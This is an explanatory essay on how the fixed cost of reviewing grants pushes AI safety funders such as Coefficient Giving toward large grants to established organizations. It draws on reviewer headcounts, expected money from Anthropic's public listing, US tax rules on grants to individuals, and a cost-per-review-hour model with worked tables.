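# How the fixed cost of reviewing grants steers AI safety funders toward large grants and established organizations

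## Who decides on AI safety grants, and how much money passes through each reviewer?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. AI companies do some of this work themselves. Much of the rest depends on grants, money that philanthropic funders give to people or organizations for a stated purpose without expecting repayment. Grantmakers are the staff who investigate grant requests and recommend which ones to fund.

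Reviewing a $5 million grant request takes longer than reviewing one for $50,000, but nowhere near a hundred times longer. A funder with plenty of money and few grantmakers therefore has a reason to prefer large grants and organizations whose work its staff already know, even if it thinks well of small projects and newcomers. The strength of that reason depends on how many people review AI safety grants and how much money they have to give out.

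### From application to payment

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes the job first-hand. Julian Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, after two and a half years on its AI governance and policy team. Usually, someone sends a proposal. The grantmaker reads it, investigates, and, if the project looks worth funding, writes a recommendation for the senior people who approve grants. Those people may have little time and little knowledge of the subject, so part of the job is arguing the case to them. The steps after approval are the grant agreement, the payment, and some follow-up during the work.

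Besides approving or rejecting a proposal, a grantmaker can ask for a budget that expands one part of the project and shrinks another, change the length of the grant, suggest an extra hire, or make the second half of the money conditional on milestones.

All of this is passive grantmaking, which means evaluating proposals that applicants send in. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker identifies a gap in the field, then finds or recruits someone the funder can pay to fill it. That can mean drafting a plan for a new organization and pitching it to possible founders, or persuading an existing grantee to take on new work. Hazell also counts designing new funding programs as active grantmaking. A recent example is Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives.

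Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the team Hazell worked on, described its grants in May 2026 as a mix of incoming proposals, renewals for existing grantees (with a special focus on expanding the best performers), and new groups that staff help create. He wrote that the mix had shifted toward creating new groups because many important gaps had attracted no good applications.

Every grant has to clear the funding bar, which is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant instead of keeping the money for later. The grantmaker estimates a project's expected value, and a decent project can fall short simply because the funder expects to find better ones next year. Clearing the bar doesn't guarantee a grant. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject proposals that were plausibly above it, or leave them in the queue too long, mostly because the staff lacked the time to evaluate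 them.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest AI safety funder by a wide margin. Cari Tuna formed it with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL in November 2026. Most of its money comes from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, but other donors provide a growing minority. In 2025, it directed over $200 million from those donors across all its causes, more than double the year before.

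Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people into the field and training them) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Its total for 2026 is on track to pass $1 billion, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient's grants vary widely in size. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, now a large training program for AI safety researchers. In September 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, was running on a $36 million Coefficient grant. Project Tailwind offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization at scale, with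 more for exceptional teams, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. These figures are maximums and prominent examples, so they are a poor guide to the median grant. Coefficient Giving also lists programs for individuals, including scholarships, fellowships and support for career changes.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, relies partly on part-time grantmakers. As Muehlhauser understands it, nearly all its grants respond to applications, which would make it an almost purely passive grantmaker. According to thezvi's *AI #189*, in October 2026 the fund was offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI companies inspect one another, though the prize is better evidence of how much the fund can give than of its usual grant size.

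Longview Philanthropy has its own AI program and advises major donors on their AI safety giving, so the money for a grant its staff investigate may come from one of those donors. Hazell's list of places that hire grantmakers also includes Macroscopic Ventures, which both invests and makes grants; the Future of Life Foundation; and the Astralis Foundation, a newer and smaller funder that he was about to join.

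Small grants, below about $150,000, typically go to an individual, a new group or a pilot project. Some funds exist largely to make them, as the Long-Term Future Fund did until it closed. Its managers took applications on a rolling basis for AI safety and other causes concerned with the long-run future.

### Dollars per reviewer

In March 2026, Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and calls it low-confidence. Adding program leaders, advisers and people in related jobs brings the count to perhaps 70 to 90.

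Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to provide about $1 billion for AI grants in 2026. That is about $17 million per reviewer if there are 60 reviewers, $33 million if there are 30, and $11 million if there are 90, which is Hazell's widest headcount.

A reviewer giving out $17 million a year in $100,000 grants would have to approve 170 grants, more than three a week, and would still have to read and decline the other applications. If the grants were $2 million each, the reviewer would need to approve only eight or nine.

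The estimate of $17 million to $33 million per reviewer is fairly reliable as an order of magnitude, but not very reliable as an average. The largest problem is that it divides one donor's billion dollars by a headcount that covers every funder. Muehlhauser mentioned dozens of other AI safety funders that Coefficient advises, some with billions to give, and each extra $100 million from such funders would add between $1.7 million and $3.3 million per reviewer. The true average is therefore probably higher, unless the headcount is too low.

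Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient on work other than grantmaking, such as advising grantees, hiring, and writing strategy memos. If his headcount refers to whole jobs, and if his own habits were typical (he warns that others' experience may differ a lot), a full year spent on grantmaking corresponds to $25 million to $50 million in grants. An average also hides the difference between a reviewer who renews grants to a few large organizations and one who reads hundreds of requests from individuals.

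The figures also come from people who had reason to make the job look consequential. Muehlhauser was recruiting for Coefficient when he wrote that a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Hazell was arguing that too few people consider grantmaking as a career. The spending figure has since gained some support, because Coefficient's account of its commitments through August fits a total of about $1 billion, although that account is self-reported and may define AI work differently. The headcount is still based on 20 minutes of work by Hazell.

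### The money expected from AI-company shareholders

Much more money may be coming, because founders, employees and early backers of the leading AI companies hold shares that have risen enormously in value, and some have promised to give a large part away. Giving shares away becomes far easier once a company lists on a stock exchange. A May 2026 blog post by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that intended giving could rise by $37 billion a year or more across all causes. KSL cites this estimate as napkin math.

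Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has now listed. Anthropic (2026) closed its initial public offering on November 20, 2026, having sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The gifts tied to the listing are mostly in stock, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out their terms:

- The company has put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it owns. The stake was worth about $74 billion at the closing price of November 23. Anthropic has announced no timetable for paying any of it out.
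- Employees have pledged roughly $23 billion in stock, by a TechCrunch estimate at $95 a share, and the company's matching gifts would add about $53 billion.
- The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their own holdings, some $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic's filing with the securities regulator calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Very little of this could have reached a grantee by the end of 2026. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the co-founders face restrictions of up to a year. Employees may also put shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors recommend gifts later and have no annual payout requirement.

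It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. The examples in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) are large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to specific populations, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It was still an open question in October who would choose the recipients, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, another Associated Press story. Groups working on global health and animal welfare are also courting the employees.

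The sums are also unstable. Anthropic's shares fell below the offering price at one point, then rose to 45% above it by early December (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth already depends on AI, in which case a crash would hurt old donors as well as new ones.

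OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has not gone public. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 (Dina, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, 2026) and had hoped to list that year, but now aims for the first half of 2027 (Exame, *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões*, 2026, citing the Financial Times). Its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of those holdings. AI Resilience, one of the foundation's three priority programs, covers technical work on reducing AI's risks, so some of its future grants could overlap with AI safety funding.

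Even 2% of the Anthropic employees' pledges and matching gifts, spread over three years, would provide about $500 million a year for AI safety. Without new hires, each of the 30 to 60 reviewers would have to place another $8 million to $17 million annually.

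## What does it cost to review a grant, and how much of the cost depends on its size?

Whether reviewers could grant that much extra money depends on how long each grant takes them. No AI safety funder appears to have published its staff hours per grant. Coefficient Giving publishes the length of its process in weeks and the hours it asks of applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has published how many applications it received and how many it funded, and some of its managers have guessed at the hours involved. Estimates of how long each step takes therefore have to rely on guesses like these and on funders' descriptions of their process.

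The review cost of a grant is all the staff time and money a funder spends on deciding, approving, paying and following up, including time spent on applications the funder declines. The fixed cost is the part that would stay the same if the grant were ten times larger.

### Before approval

Someone has to read every application at least once. The reading time depends on the application form and on how clearly the applicant writes, and hardly at all on the amount requested.

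Coefficient usually finds its grantees itself, so its process tends to start with a conversation. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator then writes a short note for senior colleagues, who decide whether the idea deserves a full investigation. Some teams ask for this note only for especially large or complex grants. Others normally ask for it but may skip it for renewals that aren't much bigger than the last grant, or for grants from small pools that certain senior staff can spend without the standard approval.

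Questioning the applicant takes longer for larger grants, because a bigger budget covers more hires and activities. A typical Coefficient investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, while complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months. An earlier description, from when Coefficient was still Open Philanthropy, said that a small or urgent grant, or one to a familiar organization, could take a week or less, and a larger or more complicated one could take more than nine months. These durations are calendar time, during which a grantmaker also works on other grants, so they suggest that investigations grow with the grant but don't show how fast the work grows.

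The time spent checking references depends more on how well the funder knows the applicant than on the size of the grant. A phone call about a researcher takes as long whether she wants $30,000 or $300,000. Around 2019, an LTFF manager estimated that reviewing an applicant the fund knew only from the application would take at least five extra hours, and often ten, for interviews, testimonials and a closer look at the plan. A large organization has more people to ask about, but a funder will usually care most about its few leaders.

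The expertise needed to review a grant depends on its subject. A $40,000 project in an obscure branch of mathematics can need the same specialist as a $4 million one, although a funder may want a second specialist before spending $4 million.

Even a small grant needs a write-up of some minimum length. According to *Our grantmaking process*, one manager at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small AI safety fund, assesses the benefits, drawbacks and cost of each application and scores it from -5 to +5. The other managers can then read the assessment and add their own scores. More elaborate analysis is optional. A commenter on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* guessed that LTFF managers made explicit cost-effectiveness calculations for only 5–20% of grants.

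Internal approval at Coefficient often takes one or two weeks. Senior staff probably argue longer about a $10 million grant than about a $100,000 one, but they have to learn what the project is either way.

The staff time a grant takes may depend more on how it starts than on its size. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2026), said that active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than evaluating proposals or renewing grants. A large grant to a group that Coefficient helped create can therefore take much more staff time to arrange than a renewal of the same size.

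### Declined applications

A funder has to read all its applications to find the good ones, so the time it spends on the ones it rejects is part of the cost of the grants it makes.

Between March 2022 and March 2023, the LTFF received 878 applications and funded 263 of them, for about $9.1 million, according to its chair at the time. That is 3.3 applications per grant and a mean grant of about $35,000. Over its lifetime, the fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, so the long-run mean was a little higher, under $43,000.

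The fund turned down about 2.3 applications for each grant it made in 2022–23. If we assume that a refusal takes one hour and a successful application takes six, each grant took 8.3 hours of review. The fund was much more selective in 2020, when it made 34 grants from 211 applications, turning down about 5.2 for each grant. Under the same assumptions, a grant in 2020 would have taken 11.2 hours, nearly half of them spent on refusals, even though the mean grant was only slightly larger at $38,000.

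The LTFF's staffing gives a rough check on these hours. Its managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week for the fund, alongside other jobs, and in 2020 there were five of them. Five people working those hours would put in 780 to 2,600 hours a year, or one to three hours for each application in 2022–23 and 3 to 10 hours for each grant made. The number of managers changed often, and the calculation leaves out the operations staff and the one full-time employee of EA Funds, the organization that ran the LTFF. Still, most unfamiliar applicants cannot have received five to ten extra hours of attention unless the fund had many more managers than it did in 2020.

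Refusing a grant early costs a funder much less than refusing it late. At Coefficient, more than 99.5% of the grants that senior staff conditionally approve are eventually funded, so the legal work after that point is almost never wasted. A refusal at the end of a long investigation wastes most of the other steps. According to Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy*, some of Coefficient's teams have had a policy of paying applicants refused at that stage, generally up to $2,500 for the first 2 to 10 hours of the applicant's time and up to $250 for each further hour. These payments come on top of the cost of staff time.

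The ratio of 3.3 to 1 comes from a fund that took applications from anyone at any time. A funder that chooses whom to approach has fewer proposals to decline, but it spends time on conversations that don't lead to grants. No AI safety funder seems to have published a count of those conversations.

### Legal checks, payment and reporting

A small grant can take more legal work than a large one because the requirements under US tax law depend mostly on who receives the money. Grants to public charities, which are tax-exempt organizations that typically draw their support from many donors or from government, are the simplest. New groups often lack this status, and independent researchers can't have it.

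Much philanthropic money sits in private foundations, charities that usually get their money from one family or company. A private foundation owes tax on a grant to an individual for travel, study or similar purposes unless the grant meets several conditions, which the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants* sets out (the IRS is the US tax authority):

- The foundation has to choose recipients objectively and without discrimination, from a group broad enough to count as charitable. The people choosing must not stand to gain from the choice.
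- It has to follow a procedure that the IRS approved in advance.
- The grant has to be a scholarship, a fellowship, a prize, or money for a purpose such as producing a report, achieving a specific objective or improving a skill. Most grants to independent researchers would presumably fall under the last of these.

Getting the advance approval is mainly a set-up cost, because the IRS evaluates a foundation's whole system rather than each grant. According to Candid's *The Fine Print*, the approval also covers later programs whose procedures do not "differ materially" from the original ones, though a foundation executive quoted there found that phrase hard to define.

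According to the IRS's *Advance approval of private foundation grants*, the foundation also has to keep records for every grant. These cover how it evaluated the recipient, its relationship, if any, to the recipient, the grant's amount and purpose, and follow-up information, including annual reports. It has to keep files on the people it turned down too, since IRS examiners may sample them. The rules on individual grants don't apply if the foundation funds another organization that selects the individuals completely independently, which is part of the appeal of intermediaries.

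A private foundation usually has to follow a different rule, called expenditure responsibility, when it funds an organization that is not a public charity, such as another private foundation, a social welfare organization, or an unincorporated group without charitable status. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, the foundation must first look into the grantee's history, managers and practices. An officer of the grantee then signs a commitment that the grantee will return any money not used for the grant's purpose, keep records, report every year, and spend none of the grant on lobbying or influencing elections. The initial inquiry can be lighter for a smaller grant, but the signed commitment and annual reports are required for grants of any size.

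The foundation also has to report each of these grants to the IRS every year until the grantee has spent the money. The IRS's *Reports to the Internal Revenue Service* lists seven items for each grant, from the grantee's address to the results of any checks on its reports, and the list is the same for a $20,000 grant as for a $20 million one. When one foundation left a grant off its annual return, the IRS ruled that the grant was taxable even though the foundation had added it in a late amendment.

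Grants to foreign organizations add a step. If the IRS does not recognize the organization as a public charity, the foundation can obtain a determination that the organization is equivalent to one. Without that determination, the IRS requires the foundation to exercise expenditure responsibility.

Donor-advised funds, where Anthropic's employees may put some of their shares, face a stricter limit. The United States Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023) imposes a 20% tax on the sponsoring organization, which legally owns the account, for any payment from the account to an individual. A manager who knowingly agreed to the payment owes another 5%, up to $10,000. A $50,000 grant to an independent researcher would cost the sponsor $10,000 in tax and the manager $2,500. Grants to most public charities are exempt from these taxes, but grants to other organizations need expenditure responsibility,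 as they do at a private foundation.

An exception covers accounts that support individuals' travel, study or similar work. The sponsor has to appoint everyone on the selection committee, the donors can't control the committee, and the sponsor's board has to approve an objective procedure in advance. Setting this up takes work, so the exception is a poor fit for a single small grant. The government proposed rules in 2023 that could bring more accounts under these limits, but had not finalized them by May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule*.

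A donor with an account like this could recommend $5 million to an established public charity with almost no extra legal work, but to send $50,000 to a researcher with no organization, the donor would have to find a suitable intermediary or pay the tax.

Caleb Parikh (2026) writes in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the LTFF's parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, could comfortably handle most of the fund's grants. But many of the grants he was most excited about were legally complex or risky for the charity's reputation, including grants to individuals, for-profit companies, and projects close to policy or advocacy. Many of these took disproportionate time, and he found himself limiting what he would consider to suit the charity's operations. Parikh was explaining why he and his colleagues were leaving, and he doesn't say how many hours these grants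 took. The rules for private foundations were probably not the main cause of the extra time, because the Centre takes donations from the public, and public charities have more latitude to fund individuals.

At Coefficient, by contrast, the median wait between approval and payment in 2024 was 22 days for individuals, the same as for US nonprofits other than universities. It was 40 days for international nonprofits, 50 for US universities and 76 for international universities. Being abroad or being a university seems to cause more delay than being an individual. A funder with a specialist grants team and several legal routes for paying people can evidently pay individuals quickly. Staff may still do a lot of work during a short wait, but these figures are a reason to doubt that grants to individuals are always slow or difficult.

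Sending a payment costs about the same for any amount, unless the funder splits it into installments. An estimate from EA Funds' early years put its overhead at $2,000 to $3,000 per grant, with one additional grant adding perhaps $1,000 to $2,000. That additional cost would be 10–20% of a $10,000 grant, but at most 0.2% of a $1 million grant. Nearly all of EA Funds' variable operating costs came from making grants rather than handling donations, according to a comment under *EA Funds organisational update*.

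Some platforms charge a percentage instead. Lightcone Commons, a new system in which several funders share applications, has a 3% platform fee and a 2% fee for evaluators. Together, these would come to $1,000 on a $20,000 contribution and $100,000 on a $2 million one. The fees on the larger contribution may well cover some of the cost of handling the smaller one, so percentage fees are poor evidence that larger contributions take more work.

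Larger grants tend to get somewhat more follow-up after payment. Coefficient's investigators commonly ask for an update every six months, but some grants, especially smaller ones, have no check-ins, and others have more frequent ones. Coefficient doesn't ask for formal written reports by default, but the law typically requires them for individuals, for-profit companies, lobbying projects, and foreign organizations without US tax-exempt status.

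### How fixed is the fixed part?

Jay K, a forum commenter responding to lukeprog's post in July 2026, claimed that legal risk and operating cost rise roughly in proportion to the number of grants, regardless of their size. If so, ten grants of $50,000 cost about ten times as much to administer as one grant of $500,000. Jay K offered no data. He or she also noted that some grants cost more than others, such as those that pay an individual, send money overseas, or carry restrictions because the funder doesn't fully trust the recipient. The tax rules support the claim for the legal and administrative steps, but it doesn't cover the time a grantmaker spends judging whether a project is good.

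Michael Aird, a fund manager at EA Funds, guessed in 2021 that there was a moderate correlation between the sum an applicant requested and the time managers spent evaluating the request. He thought that evaluating small grants led to fewer dollars granted per hour of evaluation, but only moderately fewer. He called these quick personal views and had not looked at the data systematically. EA Funds' grants were typically between $5,000 and $200,000 then, so the grants he was comparing were mostly fairly small.

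A correlation measures how reliably review time rises with grant size, but not how steeply. If every $5,000 request took 5 hours and every $200,000 request took 10, the correlation would be perfect, but the small request would take 20 times as many hours per dollar. Aird's belief that small grants are only moderately less efficient is harder to reconcile with a large fixed amount of review time per grant. For him to be right, a $100,000 request would have to take several times as long as a $10,000 one. This is plausible for the smallest requests, which a manager might settle in minutes, but much less so once each applicant needs an interview and a couple of references.

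The best measurements of administration costs come from outside AI safety. The National Audit Office's *Making grants efficiently in the culture, media and sport sector* (2008) found that British funders in that sector gave out about £1.8 billion a year and spent about £200 million on administering grants and related activities. The Museums Association (2009) reported that the cost of making a grant ranged from £380 to nearly £10,000, and was highest when specialists such as architects had to assess the project. The cost per pound also varied widely, from 3p at the Big Lottery Fund to 35p in an Arts Council program for individuals, according to ArtsProfessional.

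Grants to individuals are usually small, so the 35p figure is consistent with small grants costing more per pound. But the two programs also differed in other ways, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap came from size. The Public Accounts Committee's *Forty-Ninth Report* found that even these funders, which answered to Parliament, had little information about what their grantmaking cost.

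"Fixed" is therefore too strong a word for the whole review cost, though it describes part of it well. If S is the size of the grant, its review cost C is

C(S) = F + V(S)

F, the fixed part, covers the first reading, basic reference checks, a minimum write-up, the legal forms, processing the payment, and a share of the time spent on applications the funder refuses. V(S), the part that rises with the grant's size, includes questions about a longer budget, extra experts, senior discussion and closer monitoring. F also varies by applicant, and is higher for someone the funder has never met or a recipient whose legal status triggers extra duties.

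Suppose F is 8 hours, and V is 2 hours for a $35,000 grant and rises with the square root of the grant's size. Review would then take 10 hours for $35,000, about 14 hours for $350,000, and 28 hours for $3.5 million. The largest grant takes nearly three times as long as the smallest, but less than one hour per $100,000, compared with 29 hours for the smallest. These numbers are invented, apart from the 10 hours, which is the top of the range that five LTFF managers could have supplied. Even if V rose in proportion to the grant's size, small grants would still take more review time per dollar, because F would be spread over fewer dollars.

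## Why does scarce review time favor large grants?

The extra review time that small grants take matters mainly when a funder runs out of staff hours before it runs out of money. Stephen McAleese, who had recently published an overview of AI safety funding, argued in 2023 that a funder that can review only a limited number of grants a year has an incentive to make a few large ones. He made this argument in a comment on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use.

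McAleese thought that Redwood Research, for example, might get $1 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) more easily than an individual could get $10,000 from the LTFF. Both grants would probably take similar administrative effort, and a funder would be more likely to trust a well-known organization.

He also compared the two funders' AI safety grants in 2022. Open Philanthropy made 53 grants totaling over $70 million, with a mean of about $1.3 million and a median of $239,000. The LTFF made 135 grants totaling about $5 million, with a mean of $38,000 and a median of $19,000.

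These figures fit the argument but don't establish it, because the two funders had very different budgets and looked for different kinds of projects. Another problem with the Redwood example is that it involves two separate teams. Reviewing a small grant takes time away from a large one only if the same people could have worked on either, and an LTFF manager who skipped a $10,000 application couldn't have used the time to approve $1 million for Redwood at Open Philanthropy.

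### A bigger budget with the same staff

Take a single funder, then, with N reviewers who each spend H hours a year on grants. If each grant takes h hours, including its share of the time spent on refusals, the team can make N × H / h grants a year. To spend a budget of B, it needs an average grant of

B × h / (N × H)

Suppose there are 50 reviewers, each with 1,200 hours a year for grants, and each grant takes 40 hours. The 50 is within Hazell's estimate for the whole field, and 1,200 hours is about two-thirds of a working year, in line with his guess about his own time. The 40 hours is invented. Together the reviewers have 60,000 hours a year, enough for 1,500 grants. To spend $1 billion a year, they would have to make grants averaging about $667,000, and to spend $3 billion, the average would have to be $2 million.

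According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Macroscopic Ventures is more than tripling its giving in 2026, and Longview Philanthropy appears to have already tripled its own.

A funder whose budget triples could keep its average grant at $667,000, but it would need 150 reviewers or would have to cut the time per grant to about 13 hours. It could also leave some of the money unspent. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, says that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have moved usually sits in an account for another year. 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient, warns in its career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money might take years to deploy. Delay does harm if the work is urgent, but the formula requires a larger average grant only if the funder insists on spending the whole budget.

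The example also assumes that a $2 million grant takes no longer to review than a $667,000 one. If the larger grants took 50 hours each, the team could make only 1,200 of them, and they would have to average $2.5 million.

An average of $667,000 doesn't rule out small grants, though. The team could reach it with 1,400 grants of $50,000 and 100 grants of $9.3 million. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants were similarly lopsided, with a mean more than five times the median. So some grants have to be very large, but that doesn't mean small applicants lose out. Whether they do depends on what else a reviewer could do with the time a small grant takes.

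### The hurdle for a small grant

The opportunity cost of a review hour is the value of the grants the reviewer would otherwise have made in that hour. We can measure value relative to money kept for later, so a grant with a return of 1.5 does as much good per dollar as $1.50 kept for later. If review took no time, the funding bar would be 1, and the funder would make any grant that did more good than keeping the money.

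Now suppose a grant of size g takes h hours to review and returns r per dollar. If the funder makes the grant, it gets value worth r × g. If it turns the application away unreviewed, it keeps g dollars and frees h hours. Call the opportunity cost of each hour λ (lambda). The grant is worth reviewing and making only if

r × g ≥ g + λ × h

Dividing by g gives the lowest acceptable return per dollar:

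r ≥ 1 + λ × h / g

The 1 is the value of keeping the money. The rest is the extra hurdle for using review time, and it depends on review hours per dollar.

For a rough value of λ, we can use lukeprog's figure of $30 million for a new grantmaker's first year at Coefficient. Over 1,200 hours, that is $25,000 an hour. If the reviewer spends an hour on something else, the funder keeps the $25,000 but loses the extra good it would have done as a grant. If each dollar of the displaced grants does as much good as $1.50 kept by the funder, the loss is 50 cents on the dollar, and λ is $12,500 an hour.

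A 20-hour review then has an opportunity cost of $250,000. The table gives the lowest acceptable return for three sizes of grant, and shows how it changes if the review takes 4 hours or if an hour costs the funder only a $100 wage.

| Size of grant | 20 hours at $12,500 | 4 hours at $12,500 | 20 hours at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.04 |
| $500,000 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.004 |
| $5 million | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.0004 |

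To justify a 20-hour review, the $50,000 grant has to do six times as much good per dollar as money kept for later, while the $5 million grant has to do only 5% more. The $500,000 grant has to do 1.5 times as much, the same as the grants it displaces, because reviewing it moves money at the reviewer's usual pace of $25,000 an hour. Reviewing the $50,000 grant moves money at a tenth of that pace, so each of its dollars has to do ten times as much extra good as a dollar of the $500,000 grant.

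Assuming that every grant takes 20 hours to review overstates the large grant's advantage. If the $5 million grant took 60 hours, it would need a return of 1.15, still far below the 6.0 needed for the $50,000 grant. Its review would have to take 2,000 hours, more than a year of one person's work, before it needed the same return as the smaller grant.

The 6.0 depends on several assumptions:

- The $30 million comes from a recruitment post and describes one unusually rich funder.
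- The 1,200 hours, the 20-hour review and the return of 1.5 are illustrative. Nobody has measured them.
- The reviewer always has other grants to work on, and those are as large and as good as the reviewer's average grant.

The assumption about the displaced grants is probably the weakest. A sensible reviewer works on the best opportunities first, so spending an extra 20 hours on a small application would displace the grants at the bottom of the list. If those grants return 1.1 instead of 1.5, λ falls to $2,500, and the $50,000 grant needs a return of only 2.0. Reviewing them may also place less money per hour, because the reviewer would have found time for the big, easy renewals anyway. If an hour at the bottom of the list places $10,000 at a return of 1.1, λ is $1,000 and the small grant needs a return of 1.4. It still needs a higher return than the large grant, but the gap is much smaller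 than the one between 6.0 and 1.05.

Placing money quickly isn't enough to make an hour valuable. Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes reviews grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, objected under Luke Muehlhauser's post that he could name five organizations able to absorb an extra $10 million each. If each grant took 40 hours, one reviewer could place the $50 million in 200 hours, or $250,000 an hour. Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups, but he replied that some organizations could put more money to good use and still fall short of Coefficient's bar. If those grants returned exactly 1, the hours spent on them would have no opportunity cost, however much money the reviewer placed.

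The hurdle also falls as the review goes on, because the funder can't get back the hours it has already spent. With one hour left of the 20, the $50,000 grant needs a return of only 1.25. A funder that followed this rule would reject most small applications after a quick look or leave them in the queue, but would be fairly generous to the few it investigated. An applicant rejected quickly couldn't tell whether the reviewer thought the project was bad or just too small to investigate.

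The same application can need a much lower return to be funded at a fund that makes only small grants. Suppose a reviewer there places $35,000 in 10 hours, or $3,500 an hour, and the displaced grants again return 1.5. Then λ is $1,750, and a $50,000 grant that takes 20 hours to review must return at least 1.7. A project with a return of 3 would be well worth funding there, but the large funder, with λ at $12,500, would reject it even if both reviewers judged it equally good.

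### Why wages understate the cost

Scarce review time seems like a minor problem when it is priced at the reviewer's wage. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, which many AI safety grantmakers read, modeled a grant program this way. Writing and evaluating 1,000 applications costs about $1 million, while the program gives out $15 million in 75 grants averaging $200,000. If the average grant falls to $25,000, overhead rises to about a third of total spending. The modeler had worried that applications wasted a huge amount of everyone's time, but was less concerned after building the model.

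A commenter objected that the time of evaluators, applicants and administrators should be valued at its opportunity cost, which for many of them is considerably higher than their wage. They weren't sure this would change the conclusion. The modeler also thought that hourly wages probably undervalued people's time by a lot.

If review time is scarce, the conclusion depends heavily on the price put on it. The model's $1 million comes to $1,000 per application. Suppose this pays for ten hours at $100 each, eight of them the applicant's and two the reviewer's. This split is invented, since the $1 million covers both. The reviewers then spend 2,000 hours. At $100 an hour, their time costs $200,000, a little over 1% of the $15 million in grants. At $12,500 an hour, it costs $25 million, which is more than the program gives away. The grants would then need an average return of about 2.7 to justify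 the reviewers' time, or about 14 if they averaged $25,000.

The $25 million consists of the reviewers' wages and the value of the good other grants would have done if the reviewers had had time to make them. The funder's accounts show only the wages, so the program appears to have low overhead.

Wages would be the right price for review time if the funder could easily hire more reviewers. If it could hire as many competent people as it wanted for $100 an hour, including the cost of training and managing them, it would keep hiring until another hour of review was worth only about $100. It would then have no reason to pass up a good $50,000 grant for lack of time. λ can stay in the thousands only if something stops the funder from hiring more reviewers. lukeprog reports that Coefficient routinely hires fewer people in a round than it planned, and that it can take on only so many early-career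 people before it needs more experienced managers. Some commenters doubted that good candidates are so rare. If they are right, Coefficient could lower λ by changing how it hires.

### Scarce money, scarce time or scarce proposals

So far, the alternative to making a grant has been to keep the money, with a value of 1. A funder that is short of money has a better alternative, which is to give the money to another good project that it can't otherwise afford. If μ (mu) is the value of a dollar in its best alternative use, the hurdle becomes

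r ≥ μ + λ × h / g

The size of the grant matters a great deal in only one of these three cases, all of which assume a 20-hour review:

| What is scarce | Value of a dollar (μ) | Cost of an hour (λ) | Hurdle for $50,000 | Hurdle for $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 3 | $100 | 3.04 | 3.0004 |
| Review time | 1 | $12,500 | 6.0 | 1.05 |
| Good proposals | 1 | $100 | 1.04 | 1.0004 |

When money is scarce, the funder has already reviewed more good projects than it can pay for. The table assumes that the best of the unfunded ones returns 3. A new applicant has to beat that project, but a small grant needs almost the same return per dollar as a large one. When good proposals are scarce, the funder has both money and hours left over, so it can fund almost anything better than keeping the money. The funder may still refuse small applicants in both cases, but not because of the time their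 grants take to review.

Money and review time can also be scarce at once. Suppose a dollar has an alternative use worth 1.4 and the grants that a review displaces return 1.5. Displacing a dollar of grants now loses only 10 cents of value, so λ is $2,500. The $50,000 grant must return 2.4 and the $5 million grant must return 1.41. The bias against small grants therefore fades gradually as money gets tighter.

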